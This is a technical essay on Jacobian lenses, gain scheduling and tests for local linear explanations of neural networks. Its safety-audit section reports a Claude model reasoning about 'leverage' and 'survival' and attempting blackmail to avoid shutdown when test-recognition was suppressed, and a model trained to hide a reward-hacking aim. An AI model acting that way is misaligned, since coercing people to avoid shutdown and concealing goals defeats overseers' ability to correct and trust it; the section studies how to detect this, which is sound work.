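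To read an activation, they apply this matrix, normalise the result and convert it into word probabilities with the model's unembedding matrix $W_U$:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big).$$

Each token in the vocabulary has a lens vector, which is a row of $W_U J_\ell$. A token ranks high when its lens vector has a large dot product with the activation. An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding matrix $W_U$ directly to the activation, which is equivalent to setting the Jacobian $J_\ell$ to the identity.

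Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answers 49. In the lens readouts, 21 first ranks top about 71% of the way through the layers, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only near the end, which matches the order of the steps in the calculation. However, the readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they show only the next token.

### The missing constant

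The lens multiplies the whole activation by $J_\ell$, although a Jacobian applies to a deviation from an operating point. An average Jacobian has no single operating point to subtract, and there are several reasonable ways to add a constant back. In the squaring example, the true output at $h = 10$ is 100. Multiplying the average slope by the whole input gives 20. Averaging the full tangent lines gives $2h - 10$, which is 10 at that input. Choosing the constant that makes the predictions correct on average gives $2h + 8$, which is 28. All three are far from 100, so the missing constant is not the only reason the lens can't reconstruct an output.

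To see what the omission does to a readout, let $\mu$ be the layer's mean activation and write $h = \mu + d$. Then

$$J_\ell h = J_\ell\mu + J_\ell d.$$

The term $J_\ell\mu$ is the same for every activation at that layer, so it raises or lowers the scores of the same words every time. A correct linear prediction would have the average final activation instead. The difference between these two terms cancels when someone compares two activations from the same layer, at least before normalisation, but it can change which word ranks first for a single activation. If "spider" scores 5 and "the" scores 4, a missing constant that adds 3 to the score for "the" would reverse their order.

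Leaving out the constant may help with reading concepts. A constant can improve next-token predictions by favouring common words, but it carries no information about the current activation. Gurnee and colleagues found that in early layers, nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from its constant, so that advantage barely depended on the input. The Jacobian lens still contains the constant $J_\ell\mu$, but subtracting the mean activation first would remove it.

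### Swapping and removing concepts

A word in the readout might have nothing to do with how the model works out its answer, so Gurnee and colleagues intervened on the lens vectors. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", "spider" appears in the readout in the middle layers, though it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. They measured how much of the activation lay along the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant", swapped the two amounts and left the rest unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

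Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model uses the animal to work out the answer. If the animal swap worked because the "spider" vector already contained some of the answer "8", the two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

The same swap also worked across different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps put the intended answer first. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. The lens supplied useful directions, but the researchers had to find by experiment how strongly to apply them.

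Another experiment tested whether lens vectors work better than other directions for the same concept. The researchers found a concept's direction without the lens by averaging activations from prompts about the concept. They split this direction into a part built from 16 lens vectors and a remainder, then scaled both to the same size. The lens part accounted for only 6–7% of the direction's variance. Yet when they used it to change the item that a model reported thinking of, the new item reached the top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. The lens had an advantage on this task because it was built from effects on output words. On two-step questions, where the model never says the concept, the gap was smaller but still large, at 61% against 28%.

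Removing lens vectors impaired some abilities much more than others. At each position, the researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors, except those for words the model was already likely to output next. When they did this over a wide range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while performance on sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions barely changed. Performance on arithmetic word problems dropped more when the model had to answer directly than when it could write out its steps.

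### Is the lens an approximate regression?

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) use Stein's lemma in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* to argue that the average Jacobian approximates the best linear prediction of the model's final activations at the current and later positions. Ostrow and colleagues object that this argument requires Gaussian activations. Transformer activations are far from Gaussian, with heavy tails and a few values orders of magnitude larger than the rest.

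The objection is serious because one rare large value can matter a lot, as the squaring example shows. Yan and colleagues partly anticipated it. They derive an exact formula for the gap between the two maps. Under this formula, the gap is zero for Gaussian inputs. They also report that in Qwen3-8B both this gap and the error from curvature shrink towards the output. But their formula for the total error adds the squared difference between the matrices directly to the squared prediction error, without accounting for how much the activations vary. In the squaring example, using a slope of 2 instead of 10 adds $8^2 \times 9 = 576$ to the mean squared error, whereas their formula would add only $8^2 = 64$.

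Neither side of this exchange addresses the effect of other positions in the prompt. Yan and colleagues treat the final activations as a function of the activation at one position, but the final activations also depend on the rest of the prompt. Even perfectly Gaussian activations would therefore not make the two maps equal.

The lens may be more useful because it uses derivatives instead of a regression. The public review that Anthropic requested argues that a derivative captures what an activation represents at that moment, without the associations that later layers would add. A regression can't separate the two. If an activation represents basketball, a regression predicts what the final layer will contain whenever basketball is present, so it includes everything that tends to accompany basketball or that later layers compute from it.

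The comparisons between lenses fit this argument. Gurnee and colleagues tested the lenses on six sets of prompts for which they knew what intermediate concept the model had to compute. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts best on all six, though its lead over the logit lens was small on two of them. The tuned lens did worst and tended to show the final answer too early. On a question whose steps were "color", "Mars" and "red", it gave "red" from 38% of the model's depth onwards. However, the tuned lens was the best at predicting the next token, and the Jacobian lens was the worst.

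The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens differ in their targets as well as their methods, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using derivatives instead of regression. The tuned lens predicts only the next token, while the Jacobian lens includes effects on later positions. According to the review, versions of the Jacobian lens limited to the current position were only slightly better than the logit lens on these tests. Much of the Jacobian lens's advantage may therefore come from including later positions.

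Gurnee and colleagues also built a "template lens" that is closer to a regression. For each word, it takes the mean activation just before the word would appear, subtracts the overall mean and multiplies by the inverse covariance matrix. Under the assumptions of Stein's lemma, this would give roughly the same vector as the Jacobian lens. The two lenses performed about equally well on single-token concepts, so derivatives may not be essential for finding useful directions. But the template lens sometimes produced the answer prematurely, as the tuned lens does.

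An independent test on GPT-2, reported as a failure to replicate the lens, compared it with the logit lens at recovering the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This agrees with the results of Anthropic's researchers, who also found that the lens did worst at next-token prediction. The test did not look for intermediate concepts or try any swaps.

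Two other results from GPT-2 are harder to dismiss. The lens was also worse at predicting tokens up to five places ahead, even though averaging over later positions should have helped. Leaving the first 32 positions of each text out of the average improved the typical rank of the correct token in early layers about twentyfold, but the lens still did worse. A few unusual positions can evidently dominate the average. The review also reproduced several of the original experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B with only 25 prompts, so the method does work outside Claude. It may work badly only in small or old models.

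### What survives the averaging

An average Jacobian can behave unlike every matrix that went into it. Consider

$$\frac12\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} + \frac12\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Each original matrix responds to only one of the two inputs, but their average responds to both at half strength. Ostrow and colleagues prove a version of this for larger matrices, where each matrix has a few strong directions and many weak ones but their average is equally strong in every direction.

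The discrepancy they found in real models, mentioned in the first section, concerns these patterns of strengths. In each of four models with 2 to 14 billion parameters, they compared the average with 768 individual Jacobians from 96 prompts, which ranged from Swahili articles to recipes. All of these matrices describe effects one token ahead. The Jacobian lens also includes effects at the same position, where the residual stream copies the activation forward on every prompt, so the Jacobians it averages may have more in common with one another than these do.

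To work out which directions survive, let $K_{c,\tau}$ be the Jacobian in context $c$ for an output $\tau$ tokens later, and let $G_c$ be its average over $\tau$. For an input direction $v$ of length 1, Ostrow and colleagues write the size of the average response as

$$|Jv| = a \times \rho_\tau \times \rho_c,$$

where

$$a = \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}|K_{c,\tau}v|, \qquad \rho_\tau = \frac{\mathbb{E}_c|G_c v|}{a}, \qquad \rho_c = \frac{|Jv|}{\mathbb{E}_c|G_c v|}.$$

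The magnitude $a$ is the typical size of the response. The lag coherence $\rho_\tau$ is 1 if a push has effects in the same direction at all later positions, and falls if those effects cancel from one token to the next. The context coherence $\rho_c$ measures this agreement between contexts instead of positions.

For example, suppose a push changes an output by 4 and then 2 at successive tokens in one context, and by −3 and then 1 in another. The typical size of these changes is 2.5. The averages within the contexts are 3 and −1, with a mean size of 2, so the lag coherence is 2/2.5 = 0.8. The overall average is 1, so the context coherence is 1/2 = 0.5. The lens shows a response of $2.5 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 1$, which is less than half the typical size and has the opposite sign to the second context's average.

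This factorisation is true of any set of matrices, so it needs no experimental support. What needs testing is whether the three factors can be used to predict what the lens will find. Ostrow and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on tokens from an artificial source with three hidden variables. Each variable moves around a ring of positions, and some tokens reveal where all three are. The researchers changed one property at a time:

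- Variables that stay predictable for longer should have a larger magnitude.
- Variables that move round the ring faster should have lower lag coherence, because their effects on successive tokens cancel.
- A variable has lower context coherence if a separate signal often reverses the meaning of the revealed position.

In each case the lens ranked the variables largely in the predicted order. For lag coherence, for instance, the prediction held for every trained model at the first layer examined and for all but one at the second. In one departure from the theory, the transformers processed the variable with the least context coherence much more consistently than an optimal predictor would. As the researchers acknowledge, these are tiny models with simple tasks, so the tests support the explanation but don't show how strongly each factor matters in Claude.

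The theory also explains why the lens can find influential directions that account for little of an activation. The three factors measure how the model responds when an activation is changed along a direction, not how much activations normally vary along it. In Claude, combinations of a few dozen lens vectors never explained more than 10% of an activation's variance.

Yan and colleagues found that a small share of position pairs have much larger Jacobians than the rest and so dominate the average. In Qwen3-8B, using only the strongest 20% of pairs increased the number of places where the lens showed a correct intermediate concept by 18%, but using only the strongest 1% reduced it by 12%. Including some weaker pairs is therefore useful, but including all of them adds noise.

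Despite these problems, the results on Claude depend little on the details of the average. Gurnee and colleagues found that ten prompts were enough to beat the other lenses, and that medians worked about as well as means. They also tried freezing the attention patterns, so that the derivative includes the information attention moves but not changes in the patterns themselves. This gave similar readouts and sometimes directions with stronger effects. Freezing attention helps here as it does in other cases, though the aim here is to find directions rather than to predict a response.

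### Use in safety audits

Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to look for thoughts that Claude did not express. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down. Before the model wrote anything, the readouts included "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but also "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the lens vectors for 28 tokens related to tests and fiction, the share of runs in which the model called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180.

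They conclude that the model behaved well partly because it recognised the test. The review is more cautious, because removing a word's lens vector also makes the model less likely to write that word, and what a model writes affects what it does next. The experiment therefore can't separate a change in what the model recognised from a change in its vocabulary.

The lens also helped reveal a hidden aim in a model that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers, and to conceal this aim. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words at the start of its replies, even to questions like "What is 17 times 23?". They never appeared in a comparison model without the hidden aim, and the logit lens showed neither word. The review calls this result impressive but warns that such training may make a model constantly represent the subject it was trained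 on, which would make the aim easier to find than one that arose naturally.

An absence of suspicious words is weaker evidence. The lens has vectors only for single tokens, so "blackmail" shows up as the fragment "black", and a concept with no short name may not show up at all. The researchers cannot interpret some readouts, and they do not claim that monitoring the readouts would catch every harmful plan. The review recommends using the lens to suggest explanations of a model's behaviour, which other methods must confirm.

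### Directions and computations

The swap experiments are good evidence that the lens finds useful directions, because the swaps changed answers in ways that depend on the meaning of the swapped concept. This evidence would hold even if the theory behind the lens were wrong. But it doesn't show that a readout describes what the model is doing on a particular input, and some results from the same researchers suggest that it often doesn't.

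In one experiment, Claude was given a Spanish passage with different tasks. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often across tasks. Swapping it for "French" changed Claude's answer when it had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. But when the task was to continue the passage, Claude still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. The word's presence in the readouts therefore didn't show whether Claude was relying on it.

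A model can also use information that the readouts don't show. When Claude continues a text with lines of a fixed width, it breaks lines at about the right place, so it must keep track of their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the readouts during this task, and swapping the lens vectors that correspond to numbers did not move the line breaks. When Claude had to state the length of a line, numbers appeared and the swap changed its answer.

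*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of interpretability research, describes the aim of the lens as finding out what a model is computing internally. The readouts show only part of this, because they list concepts without showing how the model combines them. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could appear together for several different reasons. The lens also uses the same matrix for every prompt, so it leaves out the gates and attention weights that make the computation differ between prompts. A researcher needs both the word in the readout and the result of a swap on that prompt to claim that Claude answered "8" because it had thought of a spider.

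## Can several local explanations be joined to cover a range of inputs?

Several local explanations can cover a wide range of inputs if something easy to measure determines which one applies. Control engineers have long joined linear models in this way, and researchers have explained small recurrent networks similarly. None of the language-model studies discussed so far has tested a set of local linear maps together with a rule for choosing among them. The main obstacle is that a network's local behaviour depends on its gates and attention weights, which are available only after the network has run.

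### Gain scheduling step by step

An aircraft's control surfaces have a much larger effect at high speed than at low speed, so one linear model can't serve for a whole flight. Engineers deal with this by gain scheduling, which Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Gain Scheduling*, and Leith and Leithead, in *Survey of Gain-Scheduling Analysis & Design*, describe in roughly these steps:

1. Choose operating points, usually equilibria, that span the conditions the system has to handle. For an aircraft these are combinations of speed and altitude.
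2. Compute the Jacobians at each point and design a linear controller for each resulting model.
3. Choose a scheduling variable, a measured quantity that reflects how the system's behaviour changes.
4. While the system runs, use the controller for the nearest operating point or interpolate between neighbouring ones.
5. Check the behaviour between the operating points, usually by simulation, and add more points until it is satisfactory.

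The controller could flip back and forth if the scheduling variable hovers near a boundary. To prevent this, Guerrero and colleagues switch only after the variable has passed the boundary by a set margin. They then fade from the old control signal to the new one.

The Swish function shows why the last step is necessary. The tangents at 2 and −4 are each accurate near their own operating point. At −1, halfway between them, the average of the two tangents is −0.87, while the true output is −0.27. A third tangent at −1 corrects the output there, but at 0.5 the average of the tangents at −1 and 2 is −0.02, while the true output is 0.31.

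The local models also don't determine how they should be joined. Leith and Leithead point out that infinitely many nonlinear controllers have the same linearisations at all the operating points. The neighbourhood over which these linearisations hold is wide for some controllers and vanishingly small for others. In their work on wind turbines, a poor choice of controller could cancel the entire benefit of scheduling.

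### Classical warnings

Engineers traditionally followed two rules of thumb for gain scheduling. The scheduling variable should capture the system's nonlinearity, and it should vary slowly. Shamma and Athans (1988) made both rules precise in *Guaranteed Properties for Nonlinear Gain Scheduled Control Systems*.

For the first rule, let $y$ be the scheduling variable and $z$ the rest of the system's state. Each value of $y$ has its own equilibrium, where $z = z_{eq}(y)$, and a linear model computed there. Shamma and Athans show that the model's error depends on how far $z$ is from $z_{eq}(y)$, and that there is no error if the equations are linear in $z$. For example, the product $x_1x_2$ is linear in $x_2$ for any fixed $x_1$, so a model that uses the current $x_1$ as the gain on $x_2$ is exact however far $x_2$ moves. It would not be exact in this way if the scheduling variable were unrelated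 to $x_1$.

The second rule is that the system must move slowly between operating points. Shamma and Athans prove that a system that is stable at every fixed value of the scheduling variable remains stable if the variable changes slowly enough. They warn that otherwise the joined design may have none of the good properties of the local designs, and may not even be stable.

Bernhardsson and Åström reproduce an example by Shamma and Athans of a system that is stable at every frozen setting but unstable when the setting moves. It contains an oscillator whose stiffness depends on a parameter $\theta$ between −1 and 1:

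$$\frac{d^2x}{dt^2} + 0.2\,\frac{dx}{dt} + (1 + 0.5\,\theta)\,x = 0.$$

The oscillations die away for any constant $\theta$. If $\theta = \cos 2t$, the stiffness rises and falls in step with the motion, and the oscillations grow by about 2.5% per unit of time. A scheduled controller gave the same good response at every constant $\theta$, but the controlled system was unstable when $\theta$ followed $\cos 2t$.

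Something similar can happen across the layers of a network. Consider two layers with the Jacobians

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Applying either matrix twice in a row turns every vector into zero, but alternating them multiplies one component by four every two layers. Both matrices have only zero eigenvalues, so examining the eigenvalues one layer at a time would not reveal this growth.

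In a later article, also titled *Gain Scheduling* (1992), Shamma and Athans trace the slow-variation restriction to fundamental control concepts and propose a reformulation that could eventually remove it. Leith and Leithead note that engineers often cite the slow-variation theorems to justify a design but rarely work out how slow the variation has to be in their own application.

### The hidden-coupling error

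A scheduled model can be wrong even when every local slope in it is correct. Take $y = x^2$, whose slope is $2x$. Suppose someone measures this slope at many operating points, finds the formula $k(x) = 2x$ and uses it as a gain on $x$. The joined model is then $k(x)\,x = 2x^2$, which is twice the true output. Its slope is wrong too:

$$\frac{d}{dx}\big[k(x)\,x\big] = k(x) + k'(x)\,x = 2x + 2x = 4x.$$

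The second $2x$ is a hidden coupling term, which appears because the gain changes with $x$. At $x = 3$, the model gives an output of 18 and a slope of 12, but the correct values are 9 and 6.

The mistake is to multiply a slope by the whole of $x$ instead of by a deviation. Adding up small deviations, each multiplied by the slope at its own location, gives the right answer:

$$\int_0^x 2s\,ds = x^2.$$

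From 0 to 3 in steps of 1, the slopes at the middle of each step are 1, 3 and 5, which add up to 9.

Leith and Leithead, in *Counter-Example to a Common LPV Gain-Scheduling Design Approach*, show what this error can do in a control system. Their system contains the term $|x|x$, whose slope is $2|x|$. A design method popular at the time used this slope as a gain, which doubled the term. The resulting controller settled within the required two seconds on the model. When they applied it to the actual system and asked for a step from −3.16 to 0, the system appeared unstable. The controller met the requirement for a larger step, from −3.16 to 6, so the failure did not come from moving too far from the operating points.

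Their remedy is to model rates of change. For $y = x^2$, the equation $dy/dt = 2x\,dx/dt$ is exact at every point, not only at equilibria, because the slope now multiplies a small change in $x$.

A controller can also perform poorly if its operating point moves with the state. Wang and colleagues give an example in which disturbances should decay at a rate of 2. The controller calculates its operating point from the current value of a state variable, $x_2$, and corrects the deviation of $x_2$ from that point. Since the operating point always equals the current value, the deviation is zero and this part of the correction disappears. The state still settles, but with oscillations and at a quarter of the intended rate.

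Wang and colleagues also try scheduling on the target value of $x_2$. This preserves the correction, but the target does not capture the nonlinearity, which depends on the actual value of $x_2$. With a target of 0, the linearised system becomes unstable once $x_2$ falls below −1.61. Integrating the local gains along a path from the target to the current state avoids both problems and gives the intended rate everywhere.

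Besides slowing a joined system down, hidden coupling can make it unstable even when the local designs are stable. Wang and colleagues cite an example from Rugh and Shamma's survey, *Research on gain scheduling* (2000).

### Local and global parameter-varying models

Engineers use the name "linear parameter-varying model" for two kinds of model. A local model approximates the system by interpolating between Jacobians computed at a set of operating points. A global model represents the whole nonlinear system exactly as a matrix times the state, where the matrix depends on a scheduling variable.

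Olucha, Koelewijn and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Linear Parameter-Varying Modeling of Nonlinear Systems*, build global models by averaging the Jacobian along a straight line from zero to the current state. If $f(0) = 0$, then

$$f(x) = \bar A(x)\,x, \qquad \bar A(x) = \int_0^1 J(\lambda x)\,d\lambda.$$

For $x^2$, this gives a gain of $x$, and multiplying that gain by the input $x$ gives the correct output. The next table compares this gain with the tangent for a step from 3 to 4.

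| Model | Output at 3 | Predicted change from 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent at 3, including its constant | 9 | 6 |
| Global gain, frozen at 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Global gain, updated from 3 to 4 | 9 | 7 |
| True function | 9 | 7 |

Like the factorisations behind frozen maps, the global gain is exact only if someone updates it.

A local model supports conclusions about behaviour near the operating points, as long as the scheduling variable changes slowly. A global model can do everything the nonlinear system can do, so if an engineer proves that the model is stable for every permitted variation of the scheduling variable, the nonlinear system is stable too. But because the proof treats the scheduling variable as free to take any permitted path, the model can also do things that the real system never does. An engineer may therefore fail to prove that a stable system is stable.

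Olucha and colleagues also acknowledge that calculating the scheduling variable may require the entire state and input. Often only part of this information is needed. In one of their examples, a motor-driven disc with an off-centre weight, the only nonlinear term is the sine of the disc's angle, so measuring the angle is enough.

Neural networks already have the global form. For a Swish unit, $\bar A(x)$ is the gate $\sigma(x)$. For the product $x_1x_2$ at (2, 3), $\bar A(x)$ is the row [1.5, 1], and multiplying each entry by its input gives the same attributions as Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero. Golden's expression $A(x)\,x$ is a global model of a whole transformer, and it is exact for every input if $A(x)$ is recalculated each time. Recalculating $A(x)$ requires running the transformer, so the global form alone does not make the network easier to understand.

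### What could schedule an explanation of a network?

To join local explanations of a network, researchers would need a scheduling variable that captures most of the nonlinearity and is easier to obtain than the output. The obvious candidates are the gate pattern, the attention pattern and the prompt type.

In a ReLU network, the gate pattern captures all of the nonlinearity. But the gates in each layer depend on the output of the layers before it, so finding the whole pattern means running nearly the whole network. A library of local models indexed by gate pattern would also be of little use if patterns rarely recurred. In Lee and colleagues' digit classifier, each of the 10,000 test images had a different pattern.

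Attention is linear in the values once its weights are fixed, so attention patterns capture part of a transformer's nonlinearity. A 100-token prompt has 5,050 of these weights per head, or about 5.2 million across the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, so a scheduling variable would have to summarise them, perhaps by recording whether a few important heads attend to a particular kind of word. The MLP gates and normalisation factors would still vary.

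Of the three, only prompt type can be known before the network runs, but it also captures the least. Even for related prompts, the Jacobians of Gemma-2-2B's middle layers scored only about 0.5 on a similarity measure that ignores some of the differences. Scheduling on prompt type resembles scheduling on the target value in Wang and colleagues' example, which works only while the state stays close to where the target implies it should be.

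Because the network has to run before the matching map can be chosen, this approach can't predict the answer to a new prompt without running the model. Someone who only wants to understand an answer the model has already given could still look up the matching map in a library of maps that people have studied in advance. But they could also compute a fresh Jacobian for that exact input, which would be more accurate for small changes. The library would be worth having only if its maps were few enough and simple enough to understand.

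An activation from an early layer might be a reasonable compromise. In a model with 32 layers, reading the activation after layer 4 takes about an eighth of the computation of a full run. Researchers would have to measure how well such an activation determines the later gates and attention patterns.

Predicting the effect of a large change is harder because a different map may apply afterward. In a network, the equivalent of slow variation is that the scheduling variable barely changes over the deviation being explained. If it changes a lot, the prediction requires either its new value or a path of intermediate values along which to add up the slopes.

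### How many local models would be needed?

The bound on the remainder gives a rough count. If operating points are a distance $h$ apart along a line, no input between them is more than $h/2$ from the nearest one, so the error of the nearest tangent is at most

$$\frac{L}{2}\left(\frac h2\right)^2 = \frac{Lh^2}{8}.$$

For Swish, with $L = 0.5$, tangents must be 0.4 apart to keep the error below 0.01, so covering the range from −4 to 2 takes 15 tangents. A grid with 15 points along each of ten dimensions has about 577 billion points, and a language model's activations have thousands of dimensions.

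This count is far too high if the nonlinearity has a simple structure. A sum of ten Swish functions, each with its own input, needs only 15 tangents for each function. More generally, the number of local models depends on the number of scheduling variables, and adding variables in which the system is linear does not increase it.

One linear model may be enough if we choose the right variable. Bernhardsson and Åström describe a mixing tank that responds faster when more liquid flows through it. If the controller takes a measurement each time a fixed volume has passed, instead of at fixed time intervals, the same linear model holds at every flow rate. Nobody knows whether the inputs to a language model can be described in a way that lets one linear model cover them.

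### Recurrent networks

The best examples of joined local explanations come from recurrent networks, which update a stored state at every time step. These networks can have equilibria, called fixed points, which a single forward pass of a transformer does not have.

Sussillo and Barak (2012), in *Opening the Black Box*, propose finding these points and linearising around each one. They search for states $x$ that minimise

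$$q(x) = \tfrac12|F(x)|^2,$$

where $F(x)$ is the rate at which the state changes. At a fixed point $q$ is zero. The search also finds slow points, where the state drifts only slightly. Near a slow point, a linear description can work for deviations large enough for the Jacobian term to outweigh the drift, but small enough for it to outweigh the curvature.

One of Sussillo and Barak's networks had 1,000 units and stored three bits. Input pulses could set each bit to +1 or −1. From 600 starting states, the search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable, one for each possible memory. Most of the others were saddles, which attract the state along every direction except one. The researchers tested the role of a saddle by gradually strengthening the pulse that flips one bit. The state passed closer to the saddle each time, until a slightly stronger pulse sent it to the other memory. This is better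 evidence than a match with the network's output, because they inferred from the local models where the switch should happen and then confirmed it with an intervention.

Another network, with 200 units, produced sine waves at 51 frequencies, selected by a constant input. The search found one fixed point for each frequency, at the centre of the corresponding oscillation. The oscillations took the state far from these points, where the linear models were not guaranteed to hold, but the frequencies calculated from the Jacobians still agreed very well with the intended ones. The constant input is close to an ideal scheduling variable because it is known in advance and determines which local model applies.

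A list of fixed points, though, does not generally come with a rule for choosing among them. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) note in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* that researchers usually choose the nearest one. Errors also build up when the linear models run for many steps, until their path diverges from the network's. Earlier studies therefore predicted only one step ahead and restarted from the network's true state each time.

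Smith and colleagues train a second network to choose the operating point. Given the linear model's current state $a_{t-1}$, it returns a point $e_t$, and the next state follows from

$$a_t - e_t = J(e_t)\,(a_{t-1} - e_t) + B(e_t)\,(u_t - u^*),$$

where $J$ and $B$ are the recurrent network's Jacobians with respect to its state and input, $u_t$ is the input and $u^*$ a reference input. The Jacobians multiply deviations, so the model avoids the $x^2$ error. It also needs only its own state to choose the next operating point, so after training it can run without the original network, although it still uses that network's weights.

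The recurrent network, the linear model and the chooser are trained together. Training rewards both the network and the linear model for solving the task. It penalises any difference between their states, and it also penalises any chosen point that is not close to a fixed point. On a three-bit memory task and a task of adding up one of two noisy signals, the linear model followed the network through entire trials. Its average error was much lower than that of the standard method, even though the standard method restarted at every step.

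The number of local models depended on the task. The memory network used eight fixed points. The adding network used two continuous lines of fixed points, one for each signal, which no finite list could cover exactly. A third network, trained on recordings from 202 neurons in a monkey making reaching movements, needed only a single linear system to cover all the movements in the experiment.

These results are less reassuring about networks that were not trained to be easy to explain. Training the two systems together changed how the memory network worked. When Smith and colleagues started from an already trained network, its fixed points moved to the new arrangement, so the linear model explained the modified network, not the original. The fixed points changed little on the other two tasks.

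The joined model may also have a hidden-coupling term, because $e_t$ changes when the state does. The Jacobian at $e_t$ describes the joined model's full response only if this change has a negligible effect. The effect is probably negligible when many nearby states share one operating point, as with the eight memories, but this would need checking in other cases.

### Expanding a language model about several centres

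Jet expansions also combine several local approximations, and researchers have applied them to language models. A jet is a Taylor approximation cut off at a chosen order, so a first-order jet is a tangent. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, start from the fact that the residual stream is a sum of contributions, $\bar x = x_1 + \dots + x_N$, from the input and the earlier layers. They approximate a later nonlinear step $\gamma$ by expanding it around each contribution separately and taking a weighted average:

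$$\gamma(\bar x) = \sum_i w_i\Big[\gamma(x_i) + J(x_i)(\bar x - x_i)\Big] + \delta.$$

The weights $w_i$ are nonnegative and sum to 1, and $\delta$ is the remainder. Repeating this through the model gives separate paths from input to output, plus an explicit remainder. Using order zero at a single layer reproduces the logit lens.

With the right weights, the expansion is exact for a ReLU. Suppose the contributions are 3 and −1. Their sum is 2, so the true output is 2. Evaluated at that sum, the tangent at 3 gives 2 and the tangent at −1 gives 0, so all the weight should go to the first. If the contributions are 1 and −3, their sum is −2 and the true output is 0. The tangent at 1 gives −2 and the tangent at −3 gives 0, so all the weight should go to the second. Choosing the right weights requires knowing the sign of the sum, or equivalently whether the gate is open. The weights therefore have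 the same problem as a gate pattern used for scheduling.

Chen and colleagues fit the weights separately for each input by minimizing the remainder. On one sentence, a first-order expansion of GPT-Neo 2.7B gave logits with a cosine similarity of 0.993 to the model's own, and the top token matched at every position. Average similarities over 100 sentences were also close to 1 for several GPT models.

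A high cosine similarity between logits can be misleading, since the logits (10, 11) and (11, 10) have a similarity of 0.995 but favour different tokens. The fit also uses the model's actual output, so these results mainly support the exact-output claim. They don't show that the same weights would predict how the output changes when the prompt changes. Chen and colleagues describe the expansions as a way to rewrite the computation for interpretation, not to minimise approximation error, and caution that the remainder may not approach zero as the order increases.

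Some short paths cover many inputs. Chen and colleagues ran paths that depend on a single token over the entire vocabulary, which gave each path's score for every two-token sequence. After Llama-2-7B was trained as a chat assistant, the share of toxic pairs fell only from 0.03445 to 0.03377, although the model's score on a standard toxicity test fell from 21.25 to zero. On the hardest test prompts, the toxicity score fell only from 88% to 84%, which is consistent with the small change in the pairs. But these paths use order-zero jets, which contain no Jacobians, and they leave out most of what the model does with longer text.

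Jet expansions provide several centres and an explicit remainder, but no scheduling variable. A scheduled explanation would also need a rule, fixed in advance, that gives the weights for a new prompt. It would also need measurements of the remainder on prompts not used to set the rule.

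## Which tests should a local linear explanation pass?

A local linear explanation should correctly predict how the network responds to any change within a stated range. Checking this takes several tests, because an explanation that correctly predicts the effect of one change may fail when that change is larger, reversed or combined with another. The next table lists the tests in the order a researcher would do them. A run is one pass of an input through the network.

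| Test | Claim it can refute | Cost | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary the size | The effect is proportional to the change | One run per size | Published |
| Reverse the sign | Opposite changes have opposite effects | One more run per size | Published in part |
| Combine changes | Separate effects add up | One run per combination | Published in part |
| Release frozen parts | The frozen parts don't affect the response | One more run per change | Published in part |
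| Use other operating points | The map holds for other inputs | One run per change, plus one per point | Published |
| Test between scheduled points | Several maps together cover a range | The same, for each gap | Proposal from control practice |

None of the studies discussed so far has put one explanation through the whole series. A function with two inputs is enough to work through it:

$$y = x_1\,\sigma(x_2).$$

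This is a gated unit, in which $x_2$ controls how much of $x_1$ gets through. At the point (1, 0), the output is 0.5 and the gradient is (0.5, 0.25). The explanation therefore predicts that changing the inputs by $d_1$ and $d_2$ changes the output by $0.5d_1 + 0.25d_2$.

### State the claim first

Before running any test, the researcher should write down the operating point, the allowed changes, the output to measure and the tolerance. Anyone who chooses these afterwards can usually find a combination that passes. In the example, the operating point is (1, 0), the output is $y$, and the allowed changes are up to 1 in $x_1$ and up to 2 in $x_2$, in either direction. The tolerance is 10% of the predicted change or 0.02, whichever is larger, because a percentage is useless when the predicted change is close to zero.

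Interpretability papers rarely state all four, but researchers who prove properties of neural networks have to. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes an annual contest between programs that prove such properties. Each problem consists of a network, a condition on its inputs, a condition on its outputs and a time limit.

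An explanation's tolerance should apply only to the output, leaving the range of allowed changes exact. In earlier years, the contest's judges accepted counterexamples that slightly broke the stated limits. One program could therefore prove that no counterexample existed within the limits while another found one just outside them, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules check the inputs exactly and allow an error of 0.0001 only in the outputs.

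### Vary the size of the change

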